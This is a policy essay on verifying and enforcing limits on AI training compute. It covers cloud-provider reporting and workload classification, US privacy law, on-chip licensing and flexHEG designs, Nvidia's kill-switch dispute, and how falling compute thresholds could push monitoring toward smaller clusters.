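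Another set of reports concerns the chips themselves. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Commerce will therefore receive a regular record of American companies' chip deliveries in these five countries, and the details in other companies' license applications.

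The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing export restrictions. The day after its release, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally. None of these requirements verifies a treaty, and the information would be of little use for checking a limit on training runs, because it mostly concerns who owns the customers, not what they train.

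### Telling training from inference without reading the data

Heim and colleagues argue that providers could supply the missing information from records like those in the table above. This involves compute accounting and workload classification (working out what type of job a customer is running).

The simplest version needs only an invoice. A customer who rents 1,000 of the chips in the example for 90 days can perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, even if every chip runs constantly at full speed. That customer cannot have broken a limit of 10²⁶ with those chips, so the provider doesn't have to look further. A customer who rents 32,000 chips for the same period could reach 10²⁶ at 40 percent of full speed, but the invoice alone would not show whether the customer had done one large training run, a hundred small ones or no training at all.

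More detailed measurements help to separate these cases:

- **Number of chips.** In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands at once. A company serving a chatbot may have just as many, but it can divide them into small groups that each answer different users.
- **Utilization and power.** Training keeps the chips busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks. Inference tends to rise and fall with demand, so a chatbot's chips may be quieter when most of its users are asleep.
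- **Traffic inside the cluster.** Chips that are training one model have to exchange results constantly, in patterns that depend on how the engineers divided the work.
- **Traffic with the internet.** As mentioned earlier, this is steady for inference and light for training.

A provider can make all these measurements without opening a customer's files. It can then classify workloads using simple rules, such as "more than 10,000 chips at steady utilization for a week", or a machine-learning program trained on labeled examples. Heim and colleagues also suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, checking the declarations automatically, and following up when the result is uncertain.

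Their main evidence that this could work comes from measurements of more than 3,000 jobs on the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. In a 2022 study, Weiss and colleagues used these measurements to train classifiers that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Other researchers had similar success with scientific computing jobs, in some cases using only power draw.

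These results are encouraging, but the tests were easier than the task a regulator would set. The classifier had to distinguish ten kinds of model, not find a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types and sizes of hardware and with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. The tests also didn't include anyone trying to deceive the classifier.

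A customer could disguise its work by adding pointless internet traffic or varying the chips' workload, although this would waste expensive computing time. It could also do a quarter of a training run with each of four providers, so that none of them sees a total above the limit. Criminals do something similar in banking, called "structuring", when they split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report. Heim and colleagues recommend monitoring the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer doing a quarter of a frontier run still needs a frontier-sized cluster for several weeks.

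Training has become harder to recognize because reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the results, has become a much larger part of it since 2024. The chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, which is inference, so part of a training run may now show a pattern of power use similar to a busy chatbot's.

### False alarms among a million jobs

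Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Because the jobs a regulator is looking for are so rare, even a low error rate could mean that most of the customers reported are innocent.

Suppose a provider runs a million jobs in a year, of which 20 are training runs that the law requires customers to report. Its classifier catches 95 percent of these, or 19, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other jobs, or about 50,000. The table shows what happens if the provider improves the classifier, or if it first uses billing records to exclude every job too small to matter, leaving 200 jobs.

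| Method | Jobs checked | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false-positive rate | 1,000,000 | 19 | 49,999 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% false-positive rate | 1,000,000 | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Size filter, then 5% false-positive rate | 200 | 19 | 9 | 68% |

Filtering by size works far better than making the classifier 50 times more precise. It also protects privacy, since the provider never has to analyze the other 999,800 jobs. If lawmakers later lowered the size limit to catch smaller models, they would lose both advantages.

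The nine remaining false alarms still matter to the customers involved. A drug company running a large simulation might have to explain its research to the provider, and perhaps show some of its code, to prove that it was not training a frontier model. An innocent customer could therefore have to reveal the information that workload classification is supposed to avoid examining.

### When can a government get the records without a warrant?

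The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police normally need a warrant from a judge to search someone's private papers. But in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect a customer's records held by his bank, because he had voluntarily given the bank the information. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine, and it seems at first to cover everything a cloud provider knows about its customers.

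The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained months of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court held, five to four, that the police needed a warrant, because such records give a detailed picture of a person's life and nobody can realistically avoid creating them. The majority called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

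An invoice for 10,000 chips resembles the bank records in *Miller*. A minute-by-minute log of a customer's computing over several months is closer in detail to the location records in *Carpenter*, but it would usually describe a company's operations rather than a person's movements, and the Supreme Court has long given companies less privacy than individuals. A reporter or a political group renting a few chips would have a stronger privacy claim than an AI developer.

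Congress has added protections that the Constitution may not require. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, and sets different requirements for different records:

- With a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, investigators can get a customer's name, address, means of payment, session times and types of service.
- For most other records about a customer, which would probably include utilization logs, they need a court order. They must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.
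- For the content of stored files, they need a warrant in practice.

The act also restricts what providers may volunteer to the government. A regulation requiring them to submit monthly utilization logs without an investigation might therefore conflict with it unless Congress changed the law.

Providers have some rights of their own. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. A cloud company could make the same argument against an official who demanded its customer list on the spot.

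These protections are much weaker for the customers affected by the November rule. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. It is unlikely to protect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia either. BIS may not need a search at all, because a data center has to satisfy the bureau to get a license, and the bureau can attach conditions to it. The operator can refuse to provide the information, but then it may not get the chips.

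#### The comparison with banks

The US government can require banks to report routinely on their customers without getting a warrant. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must tell the Treasury about cash transactions above $10,000, even when nobody suspects a crime. They must also report suspicious activity, and may not tell the customer they have done so. The Supreme Court upheld the cash reports in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). A law requiring cloud providers to report every customer whose computing use exceeds a high threshold would have a good chance of surviving a similar challenge.

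In the same case, however, Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions. Inflation then expanded the requirements, because the $10,000 threshold stayed the same for half a century while prices rose about sevenfold. Banks therefore had to report ever smaller sums in real terms.

As chips get faster, it will also take fewer of them to reach a threshold set in TPP. Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, more than twice the rating of the GPUs in Perkins Coie's comparison, so roughly 330 of them reach the November rule's limit. If a future chip were ten times as fast as a B200, about 33 would reach it. Lawmakers could prevent this by reviewing the threshold every year or two, or by making it expire unless they renew it.

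### Privacy objections and the usual replies

In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would do the verifying, how they would keep the information secure, and whether giving it to a government would violate personal privacy or expose trade secrets. They want strict limits on what verifiers may collect. But their examples of suitably limited information include snapshots of a model's weights, which may be a developer's most valuable secret.

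They also recall the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could settle the matter, so it remained unclear how far the government can force a technology company to work for it. Building and running a classifier to look for suspicious customers is closer to what Apple refused to do than handing over an existing invoice, which is a much smaller burden.

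Supporters of compute checks reply that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone, which is largely true for individuals. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 GPUs would cost about $13 million a year, so no student or small business will cross the threshold by accident. But providers must still look at accounts below the threshold, and work out which ones belong together, to catch a customer who splits a large order among ten accounts. Catching a customer who uses several providers requires somebody to combine those providers' records, so Heim and colleagues recommend standardizing and aggregating reports across providers. That could put information about customers of many providers in one place, including some who are below the threshold at each one.

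The second common reply, that providers already have the data, is true of invoices and power readings. But only some providers collect measurements from inside each machine, and a reporting rule might oblige the rest to start. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing certain metadata could expose details of a customer's data. Existing records also become more revealing when providers share them. A provider may keep utilization logs for a few weeks to find faulty machines. A regulator that keeps copies for ten years can look back through a company's research history, or search every customer's records for a pattern that nobody was looking for when the provider made them.

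Bernabei and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the largest American AI companies had told the government they were willing to cooperate on safety. Those companies can afford lawyers, and some own their data centers, but smaller developers have to rent computing power, often from a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI models as well as computing power. If they had to classify their customers' work, they would have an official reason to study when a rival was training its next model.

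Heim and colleagues would also let providers enforce the rules by slowing a suspicious job, refusing to start a large training run until the customer proves it has notified the government, or closing the account. Providers already close accounts for breaches of their terms of service, so this requires no new technology. But a developer cut off by mistake in the middle of a training run has few places to find another 30,000 chips.

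## Could on-chip mechanisms control computing as well as report on it?

A cloud provider can close a customer's account, but it has no power over a company that owns its own chips or a smuggler who has taken chips abroad. An on-chip mechanism would work in both cases because it would travel with the chip. Researchers have designed mechanisms that would let a government, or several governments together, restrict what a chip does years after it is sold. The AI chips on sale in December 2026 have almost none of these mechanisms.

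The designs combine three functions, which could let a chip report a fact about its use, block a forbidden operation, or stop working altogether. Reporting reduces the owner's privacy somewhat, while the other two functions limit the owner's control. But blocking and stopping need not reveal much, because an owner whose chips cannot break a rule doesn't have to prove that they follow it.

### Reporting: counters and receipts

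AI chips already measure much of what they do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists counters in Nvidia's H100 that record arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw and traffic with other chips. The H100 can also sign statements about its firmware, and a regulator could also ask for signed counter readings. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them a weak defense against a determined cheater. They are better suited to domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

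A single chip's counter also shows little about a model that thousands of chips trained together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a signed "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁵ operations to a model. A processor adds up their receipts to get 9 × 10²⁵, then issues a simpler one recording only that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The verifier sees only the simpler receipt.

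To prove that it has *not* carried out a forbidden training run, a company would have to do compute accounting, with a receipt for everything its chips did, including idle time. The system must therefore hold a detailed record of all the company's work for a while, even if outsiders only receive one line of it.

### Blocking: caps and limits on linking chips

The processor can use the same arithmetic to enforce a limit. If a fourth group in the example tried to add 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, the processor could block the step that merges the results.

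A cruder method is to limit how many chips can work together. Ansari describes a proposal in which chips exchange data at full speed only within an approved group, or "pod". One version would keep traffic with chips outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second. A pod of 1,000 chips like those in the earlier example would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. This method would intrude little on privacy, since nobody has to see what the pod is computing.

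However, developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but each improvement in this kind of training makes a limit on linking chips less useful.

### Stopping: licenses that run out

In a design called offline licensing, a chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Designers use this instead of a remote "off" command, which the owner could easily defeat by disconnecting the chip. The licensing is called offline because the permission can arrive on a storage device, so the chip needs no internet connection.

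An earlier paper by James Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), explains how firmware could do this. A regulator signs a small license file that names one chip, includes a license number and allows a certain quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip checks that the signature is valid and that the number is higher than that of any license it has used, then adds the cycles to its allowance. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, a license for 30 days of constant use would need about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles. When the cycles run out, the chip halts. In another version, which Ansari takes from the research organization RAND, it slows to 1 percent of its normal performance.

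Petrie intended that design for export enforcement, where a single government would hold the signing key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes much the same mechanism as a "pause button" for AI development. A national regulator or treaty body would issue the licenses, and could refuse to renew them if it thought the risks had become too great. The two schemes could use identical chips and differ only in who holds the key.

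Through licensing, the issuer also learns which chips need more cycles and roughly how heavily their owners use them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an owner could leave a chip idle to save up its allowance, and suggests that usage reports might prevent this. With those reports, a mechanism for stopping chips would also monitor them.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

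A licensing check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across the chip in thousands of "security blocks". Each block controls a small but essential piece of circuitry, such as a switch that routes data, and halts it when the block's own usage allowance is zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises when a valid license arrives, and falls with every operation.

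To get a license, a block generates a random number, and the authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number. The chip needs to store only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who took the chip apart would not find the key that signs licenses. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the transistors on a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion.

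An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie's main concern is a secret, well-funded project trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A government with physical access is a harder case. The paper proposes a design and analyzes possible attacks on it, but Petrie did not build a chip.

Requiring licenses to run would make every chip permanently dependent on the authorizer. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, or two billion licenses a day. If someone destroyed all copies of the signing keys, the chips would stop for good. Petrie recommends storing backup keys in several places and making licenses last long enough for chips to keep running through a network failure.

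The paper doesn't address who should make the decisions, but Petrie suggests that the blocks might later, for example, permit only approved models or workloads, or keep a tamper-resistant log of the computations that pass through them. A switch intended for stolen chips could thus be used to approve and record ordinary work.

### How flexHEG would work

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed the original concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the three-part report that includes *Technical Options* and the work by Petrie and colleagues. FlexHEG is meant to replace a neutral inspector, which rival governments would struggle to find.

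Its central component is a "guarantee processor", a small secure computer between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, and part of the chip's internal state. It can also sign receipts, encrypt results so that only chosen chips can read them, and block operations.

A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), describes sensors such as a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if somebody cuts into it. The enclosure would respond by erasing the secret keys, so the chip could no longer sign anything. It could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. IBM already sells sealed enclosures for small cryptographic processors, but AI chips give off much more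 heat, and nobody outside government knows whether the best enclosures would withstand an attack by a state laboratory.

With these parts in place, the chips could enforce rules such as:

- no training run above a set size without a license;
- automated safety tests at intervals during training, with a halt if the model fails;
- no transfer of a model's weights except in encrypted form to approved chips;
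- no operation unless the chip can show that it is in a permitted region.

There are some rules that no chip can enforce. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model looking for flaws in a computer system. The computation is the same whether the model's user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

The guarantee processor can be built to verify without enforcing. In that version, it produces receipts and the owner decides whether to hand them over. Governments could punish an owner who refused, but the chip would keep working.

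*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the report, argues that this version might also make a treaty more stable. In its simple model, each of two rival powers values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the value of keeping the present balance, values losing at zero, and expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they race. Cheating is then worthwhile only if 1.5 × 0.9 × *p* is greater than 1, where *p* is the first cheater's chance of winning, so *p* must exceed 74 percent. Under verification alone, the other side can respond as soon as it detects the cheating, which keeps *p* closer to 50 percent. If the chips enforce the rules and one side secretly finds a way around them, its rival's chips stay locked while it races ahead. The numbers are guesses, and a verification-only treaty could also collapse very quickly, but the less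 controlling design may still be safer for the governments themselves.

### Who can change the rules?

The "flexible" in flexHEG means the rules are software. Petrie and colleagues want the rules to be changeable because nobody can predict which kinds of AI will be dangerous, and because any first version will have bugs. They suggest that each chip might have to install an update about every three months or stop working.

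The central question for surveillance is therefore how the rules can be updated. The guarantee processor needs broad access to the chip's data to enforce even a modest rule, and it keeps that access when the rule changes. If the first version blocked training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a later update could lower the limit to 10²⁴, and another could require developers to identify every dataset they use. Each update would reach a million chips as a signed file, without anyone touching the hardware.

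The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues says a flexHEG chip would never "phone home" without its owner's permission. But it also describes a rule under which a developer could not move or deploy a model until another party had confirmed receiving certain information, such as test results. The owner could still refuse to send the information, but would then lose the use of the model.

Dalrymple's original idea included a protection against this: permanent restrictions on what future rules could require. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, predicted that the technology would make chip registries, location checks and human inspections unnecessary. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions would probably need occasional inspections, and therefore a registry of owners and locations, and that restricting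 future updates was most likely infeasible at first. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" precisely enough for a machine to apply, then put the definitions in firmware that nobody could ever correct. The people who controlled the rules also might not agree to limit their own power.

*International Security Applications* suggests that a small group of major states or blocs should sign the updates, and that all of them should have to approve each new set of rules. If they could not agree, a majority could extend the current rules so that the chips would not all lock when the old update expired. This arrangement would stop any one government from imposing a new rule, but it would also make a bad rule hard to remove, because a single government could veto its repeal while a majority kept renewing it.

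The main alternative is to require signatures from only part of a group, such as three members out of five. Under the interim report's proposal, each update could change the list of signers and the number of signatures needed. Three governments could then sign an update that removed the other two.

Neither arrangement protects people from something all the signers want. Requiring both American and Chinese signatures would make it hard for either government to use the chips against the other's companies. It would give a dissident or a small developer much less protection if both governments agreed to collect the same information.

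The first generation might not have several signers. Petrie and colleagues describe a path in which companies build secure chips to protect their models, governments require them under export controls, and an international body takes over later. They hoped that the AI Diffusion Rule, now mostly rescinded, would create some of the demand for these chips. On this path, the first keys would probably belong to American companies or the US government, and the treaty partners would have to inspect, and eventually replace, a system that was not built for them.

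### Which safeguards bind the operator?

Supporters have proposed several protections against misuse. Some would physically or mathematically prevent the system's operator from taking certain actions, while others are promises about how the operator will behave.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What still depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published designs and code | Secret functions, if the chips match the design | Someone must check real chips, and an intrusive rule can be public |
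| Signatures from several parties | One party changing the rules alone | The signers must not act together against users |
| Signing keys fixed in the circuits | A later change in which keys work | The key holders must protect the keys and use them properly |
| A permanent minimum of allowed computing | Complete shutdown, and new rules for small clusters | Someone must choose a fair minimum |
| No forced updates | New restrictions on chips already sold | Governments must not compel owners to install them |
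| No general logging | Nothing, if it is only a policy | Future software must respect the policy |

Open designs are valuable because outsiders can read the code and report problems. But they can learn little about a chip from published code unless someone can confirm that the factory followed the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists comparing a scan of a chip with its published design as an open research problem.

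A permanent minimum limits the operator more than anything else in the table. A chip whose license or rules had expired would fall back to a fixed set of permissions, perhaps allowing any computation in a small cluster with slow outside connections. Even a unanimous vote could not take these permissions away, and Petrie and colleagues compare the minimum to a bill of rights. If engineers found a dangerous flaw in it, however, they could not force owners to install a fix. *International Security Applications* also expects a permanent minimum to be too difficult for early versions.

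A ban on logging is harder to build in. *Technical Options* lists enough memory to store months of logs among its requirements for a guarantee processor. Leaving out that memory would restrict logging, but it might also prevent the chip from accounting for its past work, which is one of flexHEG's main purposes. A more realistic aim is to keep the logs encrypted inside the data center and delete them once the verifier has accepted the summary. Software would have to enforce this, so the protection would again depend on who controls the updates.

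The best compromise is probably the one Petrie and colleagues reach. They think flexHEG would come closest to its original spirit if it only verified claims and had no way to force updates. An owner could then see a new reporting rule in advance and decline to install it. Governments could no longer tighten the rules overnight and would have to rely on ordinary pressure and penalties.

### What exists and what remains a design

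Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A mechanism "requires R&D" if it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings are based on published work, so they would not reflect any secret projects. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

| Mechanism | In shipped AI chips? | Ansari's rating |
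|---|---|---|
| Metering of operations | The H100 has counters, but they are not tamper-resistant | Requires R&D |
| Signed statements about a chip's firmware | Yes | Near-term for uses of existing hardware; R&D needed to resist governments |
| Built-in limits on linking chips | No | Speculative |
| Expiring licenses and off-switches | No | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | No | Requires R&D |
| Approval by several parties before a training run | No | Speculative |

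The August 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing flexHEG prototypes by the end of 2025. FlexHEG's supporters were also working on a demonstration built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, though they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Ansari's rating suggests that the full system was still some way off in 2026.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, and that making more secure chips and replacing the older ones would take two to five. Ansari cites a longer estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors, cameras and declared records.

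The mechanisms that are ready, such as cloud records, power monitoring and export controls, mostly suit a government supervising its own companies or enforcing its own trade rules. The mechanisms that two rivals would need most are among the least developed. Ansari also warns that these may arrive too late, because they depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and that concentration may not last.

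Firmware updates could in principle add control functions to existing chips, which could be faster than waiting for new hardware. Nvidia's recent chips already check that their firmware carries a valid signature, and Petrie's 2024 design would use existing security hardware of this kind to add licensing. Licensing also has a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later. However, a chip's owner could refuse the update unless a law, a contract or the chip itself required it.

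### Nvidia and the kill-switch dispute

In the summer of 2025, the US government lifted its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. China's Cyberspace Administration then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden access points, according to *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (Kicevski, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the regulators were worried about "tracking and positioning". Members of Congress were meanwhile trying to require location checks, so Nvidia had to reassure Beijing that its chips lacked such functions while persuading Washington not to demand them.

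NVIDIA replied through its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese, Reber denied that the company's chips had any of these and argued that they never should.

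Reber's main argument is that a kill switch is a security flaw whoever installs it. Good security uses several layers so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system, but a built-in switch gives hackers a single target. Nvidia's chips run medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as chatbots, so a stolen key could do great harm. A flaw in the hardware would also be permanent, because a company can't patch it as it would ordinary software. Reber cites the Clipper chip, a failed US government scheme from the 1990s to gain access to encrypted communications. Reber also replies that the "find my phone" features supporters like to mention are optional and under the user's control.

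Supporters of on-chip governance have a good answer to part of this. Reber's post is largely about secret backdoors and controls that work without the user's knowledge. Anyone could inspect a flexHEG design, and the owner would know the mechanism was there. The chips could also stay disconnected from the internet, with staff carrying updates and licenses in by hand. The circuit that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. The interim report adds that the enclosure and encryption would protect against some attacks that AI chips are vulnerable to today.

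The objection about a single target is harder to answer. The thousands of blocks in Petrie's design make it hard to *unlock* a chip without permission, but someone who wants to *lock* chips can attack the authorizer instead. A design fault repeated in every block could also stop legitimate work. Splitting the key among several parties makes it harder to steal, but also lets more people withhold a signature. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering to an inspector, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than hardware that nobody can break. That standard suits reporting much better than remote shutdown.

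Nvidia's distinction between optional software and compulsory hardware is also less clear now that the company requires neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software is not a kill switch, but Reber's comparison relied on customers being free to choose whether to use it, and these customers no longer are.

The flexHEG papers argue that the chips would add little to governments' existing surveillance powers. A determined government could already allow only licensed cloud companies to buy AI chips, then order them to watch their customers. If governments come to see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons, they will monitor it somehow, and a chip that issues a one-line receipt would be less intrusive than an inspector reading the logs. This argument is persuasive if the receipt replaces the inspector. But Petrie and colleagues concede that governments could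 in principle use the same capabilities for more efficient mass surveillance. Cloud companies need staff to watch their customers and could object to doing so, while a rule built into the chip would apply everywhere at almost no extra cost.

Their other main assurance is that these mechanisms belong only in specialized data-center chips and never in personal devices.

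## Would monitoring have to spread to ordinary computers?

A promise to leave control functions out of personal devices is easy to keep as long as dangerous AI needs a data center. But researchers improve training methods and data every year, so developers can match an older model with fewer operations. Governments that wanted to prevent AI from gaining a particular ability would have to keep lowering their compute threshold, and inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller clusters. If this continued long enough, they would have to check office servers and home computers.

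Export controls are under less pressure to cover ordinary computers. The United States uses them largely to stay ahead of China, and a country with far more chips keeps its advantage even if both sides learn to use each chip better. The November 2026 rule could therefore ignore small machines for years and still serve its purpose, but a treaty to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a certain kind of AI could not ignore them for that long and still work.

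### How fast the requirement falls

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the test results of 179 AI models on a single scale of ability. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given point on the scale falls by a factor of six each year.

A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.3 × 10²² after five years of sixfold annual gains, a reduction by a factor of 7,776. The chip in the earlier examples performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 10,000 of them would need about 290 days for today's run. In five years, one such chip could do the job in about a year.

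The factor of six is very uncertain. To convert ability into compute, Ho and colleagues needed families of models trained with the same recipe at different sizes. They had only three, all from Meta's Llama series. Two gave yearly gains of about 4x and 5x, the third gave 20x, and the overall range runs from 1x (no gain) to 50x. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got a factor of nine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of roughly two to six from a 2024 study.

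| Yearly gain | Operations needed after five years | Chips needed to finish in a year | Years from now until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | About 250 | 13 |
| 3× | 4.1 × 10²³ | About 33 | 8 |
| 6× | 1.3 × 10²² | 1 | 5 |
| 9× | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1, in seven weeks | 4 |

All these figures depend mainly on the trend continuing, but they also assume that small training runs benefit as much as large ones, which is doubtful. Earlier research estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations on small models and surveyed the literature on others. They could account for a factor of less than 100 at that scale, or at most about 1.5 per year. The largest gains came from changes that save more as training runs grow, especially the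 switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

A newer estimate also suggests slower progress at small scales. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year. At that rate, the capability in the example would take 14 years to reach a single chip. However, their runs were about a thousand times smaller than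 the one-chip run in the example, so the right rate for that run may be between 1.9 and 6.

Progress may also be speeding up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well OpenAI's models predict text before any specialized training. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so it isn't a measure of efficiency. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up for two years and then applied the accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. If that is right, the recent pace is a poor guide to the next five years.

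The calculation also leaves out improvements in chip speed, which would bring the date forward. But a single chip may not have enough memory to train the model, and the total covers only the final training run. A developer who had to discover the recipe would need more computing power for experiments. Five years is therefore an early date for a single chip, but inspectors would have difficulty well before then.

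### Capable models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some models that advanced the frontier, and a reporting rule with that threshold, like President Biden's, would have missed them.

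Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models if used on its own, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers, which is also the European Union's threshold. McCandlish also expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

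A tenfold cut would still leave the rule far from covering ordinary computers, since a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 1,000 of the example's chips about 290 days. Anthropic's recommendation also applies only to large developers, so it would exempt a university department however efficient its methods became. A domestic regulator can use the size condition because it knows who the large developers are, but a treaty verifier looking for a secret project lacks that information.

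backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification. In reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov added that the consequences depend on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. That seems a fair reading. The disclosure shows that a threshold from 2023 can miss important models three years later, but it does not show how low a useful one would have to be.

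### When a cluster becomes too small to find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping forbidden work on monitored chips, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain possible as thresholds fall, since inspectors can follow each chip from the factory, but finding hidden chips gets much harder.

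A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test, a program that looked for data centers in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container and use about as much electricity as a mid-size business, and there are millions of such businesses.

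A year-long run in the earlier example would need about 7,900 chips today. With sixfold yearly gains, it would need 1,300 in one year, 220 in two years and fewer than 40 in three. With threefold gains, the number would fall below 100 in about four years. To find clusters that small, governments would have to search electricity bills and sales records, rely on informants, or enter ordinary commercial buildings. Monitoring would therefore reach small businesses and universities years before it reached homes.

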